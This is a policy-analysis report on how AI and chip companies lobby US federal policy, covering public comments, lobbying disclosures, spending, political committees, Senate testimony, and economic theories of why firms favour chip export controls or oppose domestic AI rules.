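Before a federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also invite comments on broader questions, as the White House did for its AI Action Plan in 2025. A comment is the most direct evidence of a company's position because it is signed and dated and gives reasons. But a company can write one with a few days of staff time and isn't bound by it. Companies also rarely rank their requests. In its Action Plan filing, OpenAI asked for strict chip controls and for relief from state laws, and a reader can't tell which it would have given up first.

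Officials did not ask for comments on some important decisions, such as BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales, so there are no company comments on them.

The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the Action Plan. Frontier developers typically filed only one each, so the comments contain little data about them, and a percentage calculated from the full set would mostly describe private individuals. Just Security found that nearly every submission raised concerns about China, but that finding comes from a roundup and does not show how common the concern was among all the comments.

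### How much evidence companies put in their comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what commenters cite when they write to federal agencies about AI. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. They kept only proceedings that led to a government response, such as a report. After they removed attachments under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files they could not process, 2,664 comments remained, 709 of them from businesses.

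A Google language model extracted the citations. Tran and colleagues checked its work against comments they had labelled by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out were correct. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of the comment and for differences between organisations and proceedings. Their model implies these numbers of citations for a comment of typical length:

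| Commenter | Compared with businesses | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. That could explain why a company's own filing has little detail on a subject. But the association's position can't be assumed to be the company's, as Anthropic's break with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) showed.

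The study partly tested "information capture", the idea that companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. It found little support for this in public comments, since businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. But companies can also inform officials through private meetings, congressional testimony and the press, which the study did not cover.

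Tran and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion that their data support less well. They write that citing so little conflicts with the AI industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls may be a delay tactic. But their business category covers every kind of company that commented, and the figures above do not separate out frontier developers. Counting citations also treats good and bad evidence alike. In Anthropic's comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, a source on graphics cards packed with lobsters would count as much as one on $390 million of diverted servers.

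They also write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but in their table 15.6% of the research works that businesses cited came from the commenter's organisation, compared with 40.3% for universities. Of the research that businesses cited from their own organisations, 64% had not yet passed peer review, against 39% for universities. Thirty-eight organisations, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

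### Do comments change rules?

Tran and colleagues did not code what each commenter asked for, so their study cannot show whether companies that wanted chip controls argued better than those that opposed them, or whether either group got what it wanted. In the past research they summarise, early studies of federal rulemaking found little sign that business comments had a disproportionate effect, but later work with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had more influence on final rules.

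Agencies may also cite a company's comment without changing the rule in response. A researcher named Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, particularly those from well-resourced groups, to protect the rule in court.

In an earlier study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture regulators, meaning steer policy towards their own interests at the public's expense. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and nine the control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

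Seventeen interviews can show which dangers informed people have in mind, but not how often those dangers occur. The emphasis on agenda-setting is still useful here, because a company that persuades officials to discuss AI mainly as a race with China can affect both chip policy and domestic law without asking for a particular clause in either. The records in this section would not capture that influence well.

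### How to read a lobbying disclosure

Organisations that lobby the federal government must file form LD-2 within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A company with its own lobbyists reports a single good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. An outside lobbying firm reports the income it received from each client.

The rest of the form is organised by broad issue codes, such as CPI for the computer industry or DEF for defence. Under each code, the company lists the specific issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, the lobbyists' names, and the parts of government they contacted, such as the Senate or the Commerce Department. It does not have to divide its spending among the codes or bills, say whether it supported a bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed, or name the people its lobbyists met.

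Lobbying disclosures show little of some of the most important contacts. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. Chief executives seldom meet that test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in December 2025, the week negotiators were deciding what to do with the GAIN AI Act. That meeting alone would not require Nvidia to list him as a lobbyist.

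### Anthropic's report for April to June 2026

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, signed on 20 July, is unusually detailed. It lists 14 bills by name, along with a regulation, the federal budget and nine general subjects:

| Subject | Bills and rules listed |
|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking | AI OVERWATCH Act, MATCH Act, Chip Security Act, AI Diffusion Rule |
| Chips among other matters | Defence policy act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 |
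| Children's safety online | GUARD Act, KIDS Act |
| Jobs and the economy | Workforce Transparency Act, Economy of the Future Commission Act, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Defence, intelligence and infrastructure | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, Intelligence Authorization Act, Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, AI National Security Safeguards Act |

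Anthropic's seven in-house lobbyists worked on these matters with both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It is safe to conclude that Anthropic lobbied on all three chip bills that spring. In its previous report, for the first quarter, Anthropic (2026) had named only the AI OVERWATCH Act. The MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were therefore new to its list, although its earlier entry for "Export Controls and Distillation" could have covered them.

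The evidence that Anthropic supported the chip bills is its departure from ITI in September. The report does not show that support, since Nvidia and AMD also list export controls in their disclosures, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) notes, and they opposed the bills.

Anthropic named three chip bills and no frontier safety bill in its report, but this also doesn't show that it cared more about chips than about domestic safety rules. The draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act came out on 4 June and had no bill number. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached Congress three days after Anthropic signed the report. Anthropic also listed "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which is broad enough to include preemption, audits and compute thresholds.

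Counting entries is also a poor measure of Anthropic's priorities, because the company repeated much of the list under several issue codes. Each chip bill appears three times, as do the bills on children's safety and jobs. Energy infrastructure appears four times, which would make it the top priority by this method. Dividing the quarter's spending equally among the 14 bills would give about $141,000 each, but Anthropic might have spent ten times that on one bill and almost nothing on another.

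Anthropic did not list Commerce or the Treasury among the agencies it lobbied in the first quarter. It listed both in the second, when Commerce ordered it to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order probably explains at least some of the new contact with Commerce. But Anthropic listed the department under issues ranging from chips to military procurement, so the form doesn't show whether they discussed Nvidia's exports or Anthropic's own models.

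The Diffusion Rule looks odd on the list because officials had said they would not enforce it, though they had not yet formally rescinded it. Anthropic may have been asking officials to keep parts of the rule, or may have copied the line from earlier reports.

### OpenAI's shorter list

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 shows how little a company can disclose. Under one issue code, it lists only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The entries under the other two codes are just as brief and mention neither bills nor chips. OpenAI spent $890,000 that quarter, used four lobbyists, and contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Labor Department.

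In those three months, Congress argued over the GAIN AI Act and a federal override of state AI laws, and President Trump signed his order against state laws. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover all of this or none of it. Filers must list bill numbers as far as practicable, but OpenAI may have had general conversations that weren't about a particular bill. Not mentioning chips is therefore no evidence that it stayed out of the chip debate. A count of bill names would show Anthropic active on chips and OpenAI absent, but the difference would partly reflect how each company fills in the form.

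The same problem affects broader counts. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. It searched disclosures for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "autonomous vehicles" and "data centers". This is a sensible way to measure how much attention AI receives in Washington. But it counts lobbyists for Anthropic and Nvidia together, though the companies take opposite sides on chip export controls, and it may miss a lobbyist who listed only semiconductor exports.

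### What the companies spent

These federal totals come from the companies' lobbying reports and from press and advocacy groups' counts of them:

| Company | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 13.1 | January to June |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.4 | January to March |
| Google | 13.10 (all of Alphabet) | 6.5 (Google alone) | January to June |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 5.3 | January to June |
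| Nvidia | 4.9 | 2.6 | January to June |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 3.53 | January to June |
| OpenAI | about 3.0 | 2.2 | January to June |

The 2025 figures for the five largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Google's two figures are not comparable, because its parent, Alphabet, has other subsidiaries that lobby. For the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) gives $4.13 million for all of Alphabet, while Google alone spent $2.9 million.

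The newcomers spent little on lobbying in 2024. Anthropic reported $720,000 for the year and OpenAI about $1.8 million. Nvidia's 2025 total was seven times its 2024 total, which puts 2024 at about $700,000. Its spending rose sharply in the year of the H20 ban and the GAIN AI Act, and those fights are the most likely reason, although the totals alone cannot confirm this.

Most of the money in the table went to issues other than chips or compute thresholds. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta's lobbyists concentrated on children's safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other issues. The companies with the largest totals have social networks, online shops and cloud contracts to defend. Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, added up the first-half reports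 of 11 technology companies and their main trade associations and got $41.8 million, 10% more than a year earlier. Anthropic accounts for about 8% of that total.

Total spending is also a poor guide to who wins. Microsoft publicly backed the GAIN AI Act, and Amazon and Anthropic reportedly did too. The three companies spent about $30 million on federal lobbying in 2025, six times as much as Nvidia, but the bill still failed. They may have spent only a small part of that on this bill, while for Nvidia it was a central concern. Nvidia also had the White House's support.

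### Did Anthropic spend more in half of 2026 than in all of 2025?

Anthropic's quarterly figures appear on LegiList, a website that republishes the official database. Quartz (2026) reports the latest figure, for the second quarter of 2026.

2025: $360,000 + $920,000 + $1,010,000 + $840,000 = $3,130,000

First half of 2026: $1,560,000 + $1,970,000 = $3,530,000

The report is correct, with a margin of $400,000, or about 13%. Anthropic filed twice for the second quarter of 2025, first reporting $910,000 and then correcting it to $920,000. Someone who added every row in the database would count that quarter twice, get $4.04 million for 2025, and conclude that the report was false.

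The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives higher totals for Anthropic's lobbying spending in the last two quarters of 2025 ($1.18 million and $1.1 million) than Anthropic's own reports do ($1.01 million and $840,000). The newspaper may have added the fees that outside firms reported receiving from Anthropic. A company's reported expenses should already include those fees, so adding them would count them twice.

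Anthropic's spending rose by 86% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, well before the June order. Its reports for both quarters of 2026 mention Defense Department procurement, "Supply Chain Risk" and its acceptable use policy, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute directly threatened its government business and could explain a good part of the increase, though chip bills could also explain some of it.

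By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia, whose total was $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia. Until 2025, Nvidia's opponents had been mostly politicians and think tanks. By mid-2026 they included at least one developer with a larger lobbying budget, though Nvidia's chief executive still had access to the president.

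### The political committees

Companies cannot give their own money directly to candidates for Congress, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects limited contributions from employees and passes them on. Anthropic set one up in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that AnthroPAC takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and gives to both parties.

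Much larger sums go to super PACs, which can raise and spend without limit if they don't coordinate with a candidate. The technology industry put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 elections, according to Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. That is more than four times what Issue One's 11 companies and their trade associations spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

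Leading the Future, a super PAC with affiliates for each party, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

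| Group | Domestic rules | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national framework in place of differing state laws | Cites competition with China, mainly as a reason for lighter rules at home |
| Meta's committees | State candidates who favour AI development | State officials do not decide export licences |
| Public First Action | Transparency duties; no preemption without strong federal safeguards | Supports export controls on AI chips |

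Public First Action is the only one of these groups with a clear written position in favour of chip controls, and it also wants more regulation at home. Anthropic's gift to the group is stronger evidence than a comment would be, because the company spent more than five times its 2025 lobbying budget on a programme that would bind Anthropic itself. But the group had several aims and the money was not divided among them, so the gift doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gave to chips.

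Brockman gave to Leading the Future as an individual, so his money shows what one of OpenAI's most senior people wanted. It should not be counted as OpenAI's spending, although the committee's demands resemble the company's 2025 request for relief from state laws. Brockman also gave $25 million to a committee that supports President Trump, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Trump approved H200 sales to China and tried to override state AI laws, so the gift could reflect a view on either subject or on neither.

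Meta's spending through its committees supports the view that it wanted lighter state regulation. The spending is not evidence of Meta's position on chip exports, on which there is little record, because California legislators can vote on a compute threshold but have no authority over what Nvidia ships to China.

### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target in November 2025. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan. The committee said laws like his would create a patchwork of state rules and hold back American AI.

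Its advertisements instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the immigration authorities. This was an effective charge in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The advertisements did not mention that the people paying for them objected to a law on AI safety. A committee trying to defeat a candidate will use whatever argument works with the district's voters, so its choice of target is better evidence of its donors' aims than the content of its advertisements. Few candidates had done as much as Bores to put duties on frontier developers, and his record on AI was almost entirely about domestic rules.

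A committee linked to Public First Action spent money to support Bores, which made the race look like a proxy fight between Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future. But Bores criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October, even though the company had helped pay for a group that backed him.

### The results in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Leading the Future and Public First Action had both supported candidates from both parties, so neither network can claim the result as its own victory. Voters were also weighing many issues besides AI, and the fact that a candidate won after a committee spent money on the race does not show that the spending caused the win.

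The change of control affected domestic rules more clearly than chip policy. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which would let states set stricter rules, was a setback for the single national framework that Leading the Future had campaigned for. The chip bills already had support from both parties, so they depended much less on which party was in control.

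## Which companies support chip controls and oppose domestic rules at the same time?

Of eight large companies, only OpenAI clearly supported chip controls while opposing domestic rules, judging by its own statements, and only in the first half of 2025. Microsoft came close. Anthropic wanted both chip controls and some domestic duties, while Nvidia opposed the chip controls. There is too little evidence of Meta's, Amazon's and xAI's positions on chip exports to China to classify them.

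### What counts as a position

A position counts if the company took it under its own name in a signed filing, testimony to Congress, a formal endorsement or a public statement. A journalist's account of a filing also counts. Anonymous press reports, donations and executives' personal essays or posts do not count, which excludes Dario Amodei's newspaper essay against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and Elon Musk's post supporting California's SB 1047. Anthropic's resignation from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) counts as an endorsement of the chip bills because ITI confirmed the reason for it.

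Trade associations' positions do not count as their members' positions.

The comparison covers January to June 2025, when companies were responding to the AI Diffusion Rule and the AI Action Plan, and 2026 up to 4 December. It does not count positions from the second half of 2025, because some companies changed their minds, so it leaves out Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act and Anthropic's support for SB 53.

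### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. President Trump had just confirmed that he would rescind the Diffusion Rule. Chairman Ted Cruz asked all four about chips, government approval of AI models and state laws, so their answers are easy to compare. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) gives the full exchange.

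Cruz asked what should replace the Diffusion Rule, and mentioned Nvidia's view that American chips should be everywhere, even in China. Altman accepted that some constraints would be necessary but wanted a policy of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI would train its models and keep its biggest data centres in the United States, and build centres abroad to run finished models. Su's company had needed a licence to sell its MI308 chip to China since April. She agreed that national security required some restrictions, and asked for simple rules that gave allies access to American chips.

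Smith gave the most detailed answer. He wanted to drop the numerical caps on middle-tier countries and let even the most advanced chips go to data centres run by trusted providers. Those data centres would have to meet security standards, prevent diversion of the chips, keep the Chinese military from using them and block uses such as designing a biological weapon.

None of the four endorsed Nvidia's argument for selling to China. Asked earlier about winning over other countries, Altman had said he wanted "the whole world on the US stack". Taken literally, that includes China, but given the question, it is weak evidence that OpenAI had moved away from the strict controls it requested in March.

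Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to require government approval before companies release AI models, as he said Europe did. Altman said it would be "disastrous", and Su agreed with him. Smith warned against such requirements at the state level too. Intrator complained instead about rules that differ across the country.

Cruz's example was SB 1047, which he described as a registration office for AI models that California had overwhelmingly defeated. The legislature had passed the bill before the governor vetoed it, and it relied mainly on safety protocols and audits. The witnesses' answers therefore show opposition to licensing, but not necessarily to every duty in SB 1047. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said right afterwards that he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style approval.

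Altman accepted some regulation. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, though he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. But he was the least enthusiastic of the four about government standards. The other three said the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set them, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) contrasted the hearing with one two years earlier, when he had asked lawmakers to regulate AI.

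The witnesses agreed most on state laws. Altman said a patchwork of them would be "quite bad" and asked for one light federal framework, and no witness disagreed when Senator Cynthia Lummis invited objections. Cruz ended by asking whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great. Su asked for an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation". Because Cruz had offered two options, their answers show support for preemption but don't establish support for the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July.

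### A hard case: Microsoft in spring 2025

Smith's testimony shows how much depends on the definition of a domestic rule.

Microsoft counts as a supporter of chip controls because Smith wanted national security controls to keep chips from being diverted to China or used by the wrong people there. He did not say whether Chinese companies should be able to buy weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20.

For chips exported to other countries, Microsoft wanted security standards without numerical caps. It also asked for more countries in the top tier and more resources to enforce the requirement that advanced chips go only to certified data centres, according to Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Microsoft said enforcing this requirement would stop Chinese companies from renting chips through small data-centre firms in Asia and the Middle East. Its position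 combines looser limits on the number of chips with firm limits on who runs the data centres.

**Duties on large training runs.** Smith opposed prior approval, but he supported NIST standards and told senators that America could not influence other countries' rules "if you do nothing". In his last answer he said the federal government should be able to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". He may have meant that federal rules should displace state ones, or that he would accept a light federal review but not a licence. The transcript supports either reading, and he never mentioned a compute threshold, so Microsoft's view of duties lighter than prior approval is unclear.

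**Federal preemption.** Smith supported federal leadership in answer to a question about preemption, so Microsoft counts as in favour.

Microsoft is a partial case. It supported chip controls and opposed one kind of domestic rule, prior approval, but prior approval need not depend on training compute. A full case requires opposition to a duty that training compute triggers. If opposing any domestic licensing were enough, Microsoft would be a full case. OpenAI's classification is the same under either definition, because its March filing asked for relief from state rules on frontier models and gave SB 1047, which had a compute threshold, as its example.

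### Meta defended open models

Meta's filing for the AI Action Plan was mostly about open-weight models, which the company calls open source. Meta argued that export controls on these models would "take the U.S. out of that race" with China, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose writer received the filing from Meta. The company said Chinese developers such as DeepSeek would then set the standard that other countries build on. Meta also asked federal agencies to use open models and warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

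Meta defended open models well before DeepSeek became famous. In a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, Meta (2024) called open source the foundation of American innovation. According to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, the company wanted to let developers decide how openly to release a model and argued that restrictions would let other countries take the lead.

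For Meta, an export control on open models would work much like a domestic rule. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and share them, so the only reliable way to keep the model from China is not to publish it in America either.

The best objection to Meta's argument is that its openness also helps China. Platformer points out that Meta's filing didn't mention that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI*, a critic claims that Meta lobbied against the ENFORCE Act, which would have authorised export controls on models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to develop. The critic infers that Meta planned to release such models. That goes too far, since Meta could also have feared that officials would use the power against much safer models.

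Meta could oppose controls on models and still support controls on chips, but whether it did is unknown. Neither Platformer nor PYMNTS reports a request about chips for China, though both describe only parts of the filing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Meta had taken no position on the GAIN AI Act. In all its known positions, Meta defends its freedom to release and sell models at home and abroad.

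### xAI and Elon Musk

Meyer, PYMNTS and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* compared leading companies' filings in spring 2025, but none mentions one from xAI. The company may still have filed, since the White House received more than 10,000 comments. Musk was also working for President Trump that spring and had little need for a public comment to make his views known. xAI's position at the time on selling chips to China, or to countries such as Malaysia, is unknown.

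There is more evidence on domestic rules, and it is mixed. Musk supported SB 1047, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice. But xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act.

These positions are compatible if xAI accepts rules on catastrophic risk but resists other kinds, such as Colorado's. The evidence for that reading is thin, since Musk's post was personal and the European duties would have applied to xAI anyway. Still, nothing here shows that xAI supports chip controls or opposes duties triggered by compute, the two positions that make up the asymmetry.

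### The eight companies compared

"Unknown" means the evidence does not settle the question, and the company may well have a position. Recording "no stated position" instead would require checking everything the company has filed. Remarks in brackets do not count under the rule.

| Company and date | Chips for China | Chips for other countries | Duties on large training runs | Federal law overriding state laws |
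|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Keep and extend controls | Put more countries in the top tier | Voluntary testing; against prior approval | For |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Extend controls to the H20 | Keep and tighten the Diffusion Rule | Government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Unknown (Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium) |
| Google, 2025 | Balanced controls, details unknown | Reduce burdens on cloud providers | Prefers rules on uses of AI; view of thresholds unknown | For |
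| Microsoft, 2025 | Prevent diversion to China | Security standards without caps | Against prior approval; otherwise unclear | For |
| Meta, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Against restricting open models; view of thresholds unknown | Against differing state rules; remedy unknown |
| Amazon, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Against the bans | Withdraw the Diffusion Rule | Unknown | Unknown |
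| OpenAI, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Mandatory national safety rules | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Ban the best chips, review others | Track exported chips | Binding tests, safety frameworks and outside evaluation | For, with conditions |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Unknown (reportedly against new bans) | Unknown (makes some customers use location software) | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (sued over Colorado's law) |
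| Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

People are most likely to dispute how Anthropic is classified. It objected to parts of SB 1047 in 2024, and critics thought its 2026 draft bill made it too hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. If wanting softer rules counts as opposing rules, Anthropic also fits the pattern of supporting chip controls while opposing domestic rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman also told senators that some policy was good, so it would be unfair to credit Anthropic but not OpenAI for such general statements. Their spring 2025 filings do separate them, because Anthropic described circumstances in which developers should have to test their models, while OpenAI proposed a purely voluntary partnership.

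Google objected to parts of both the chip export controls and the domestic rules. It accepted the Diffusion Rule's security goals but disliked its effect on cloud companies. In the United States, Meyer reports, Google would accept federal regulation of particular uses of AI if developers were not responsible for other people's misuse. Google also wanted only a company's home government to evaluate its models in depth, which would limit foreign regulators but still allow American testing.

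Nvidia's opposition to chip controls is well supported, but the common claim that it also opposes domestic rules is not. In its January 2025 statement against the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia praised the federal government for having "wisely refrained from dictating" how companies design and sell mainstream computers and software. That suggests a general dislike of regulation, but the dispute was about exports. In December 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained about differing state laws. Neither statement shows what Nvidia thinks of duties on companies that train large models.

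Attributing trade associations' positions to their members would change these results. OpenAI and Google would count as opponents of the 2026 chip bills because of ITI's letter. TechNet, another association, asked in March 2025 for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed, according to Axios. Its members would all count as supporters of the moratorium, regardless of what each had told the government itself.

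A request for federal preemption is also weak evidence of the asymmetry on its own. PYMNTS found the same request in filings from Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which do not compete to train frontier models. IBM came closer to showing the asymmetry. Axios reports that it wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws and wanted export restrictions to focus on hardware instead of model weights. But IBM may have been trying to protect open models rather than asking for tighter chip controls.

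No company clearly fits in 2026, partly because so few positions are known. Of the eight, only Anthropic has a position on chips for China that meets the rule that year. OpenAI's call for mandatory safety rules moved it away from its 2025 stance on domestic rules, but it could still support strict chip controls or, like ITI, oppose new ones. Signed letters on both the AI OVERWATCH Act and the FRONTIER Act would be enough to classify Google or Microsoft.

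## Which business interests could explain the companies' positions?

The companies' motives are harder to establish than their requests. Seven explanations are plausible, and each would lead a company to act differently in at least some situations:

| Explanation | What a company with this motive would do |
|---|---|
| Weakening competitors | Support limits that hurt rival developers, including bans on their products |
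| Securing scarce chips | Support limits on sales to other buyers, even in allied countries, and lose interest once chips are plentiful |
| Protecting foreign sales and data centres | Oppose limits in places where it has customers or sites |
| Avoiding compliance costs | Oppose duties more strongly the more they cost |
| Raising smaller rivals' costs | Support expensive duties and resist exemptions for small companies |
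| Sincere belief about security or catastrophic risk | Keep its position when this loses money, and accept the same rules for its own products |
| Political convenience | Use whatever argument suits the audience, often competition with China, because it wins votes in both parties |

A company can have several of these motives at once, so the most useful cases are those where two explanations lead to different predictions.

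### Why companies sometimes want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Companies have good reason to lobby for rules that protect their industry because they gain a lot from them, while each voter loses only a little and rarely notices. Stigler thought industries especially wanted barriers to new competitors and restrictions on substitutes. A free open-weight model is a substitute for paid access to a closed model.

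In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, described how self-interested companies benefit from principled allies. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons, and bootleggers because they could sell illegal liquor while legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also suited the bootleggers.

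The GAIN AI Act had the kind of coalition Yandle's theory describes, made up of senators worried about China's military and cloud companies that wanted first access to chips. The theory doesn't imply that the principled supporters are wrong or that the law is bad. It also allows for a single company to be both a principled and a self-interested supporter, as Anthropic may have been when it asked for controls on the H20.

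### What an audit costs large and small companies

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from an expense that it also has to pay. The expense must hurt its rivals more, so that they raise their prices or lose customers, and the company must gain more from this than it spends. Fixed costs can have this effect because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to pay for an audit costing $10 million a year:

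$10 million ÷ $500 million in revenue = 2%

$10 million ÷ $47 billion in revenue ≈ 0.02%

The smaller company pays 94 times as large a share of its revenue as the larger one. The larger company gains overall if it makes more than $10 million in extra profit from customers that smaller rivals lose.

The result changes if the law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less, which is where California's SB 53 draws the line for its full duties:

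| Annual revenue | Audit's share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | Nothing |
| $499 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $47 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The exemption gives start-ups a small advantage over large developers. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on a $10 million cost for $2 million in additional sales, but this is a minor obstacle for a company whose revenue is rising quickly.

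Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits poorly with a plan to burden small rivals. Among the companies that had to meet the law's full requirements, Google, Meta and Microsoft earned far more than Anthropic, so any fixed cost was a smaller share of their revenue. SB 53 also doesn't require audits. Anthropic's advantage was that it already did most of what the law required.

Revenue can be a misleading measure of what a developer can afford. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a company at those minimums, a $10 million audit would take about 60% of average annual revenue. The company could probably still afford it, because it can raise about $333 million a year for AI development and the audit would equal only 3% of that.

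Delay could cost a large developer much more than an audit. Suppose a new model would bring in 10% of the larger company's revenue, and a government review holds it back for 30 days:

$47 billion × 0.10 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $386 million

A developer would lose less from a delayed release if customers kept paying for the older model in the meantime. Still, the loss could equal the cost of dozens of audits, which helps explain why Sam Altman called government approval before release "disastrous" while developers said much less about the cost of paperwork.

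### Chips for China and chips for Poland

Anthropic supports some export controls that a shortage of chips cannot explain. It asked for controls on the H20, although few American companies wanted that chip and keeping it from China would have done little to shorten Anthropic's wait for better ones. It also supports the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking machines and would not supply Americans with any more chips. Both measures would slow Chinese developers. Anthropic could want that because those developers compete with it, because they might help the Chinese military, or for both reasons.

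A shortage of chips could well have influenced Anthropic's support for keeping the AI Diffusion Rule's cap on Poland. Polish companies were not a serious threat to Anthropic's sales or to American security, and Anthropic's worry about smuggling was a better argument for capping Malaysia than Poland.

Meta fits the shortage explanation less well. It buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have benefited from the GAIN AI Act's priority for American buyers, yet it took no position on the bill. However, Meta would have received that priority whether or not it lobbied, and lobbying might have annoyed Nvidia.

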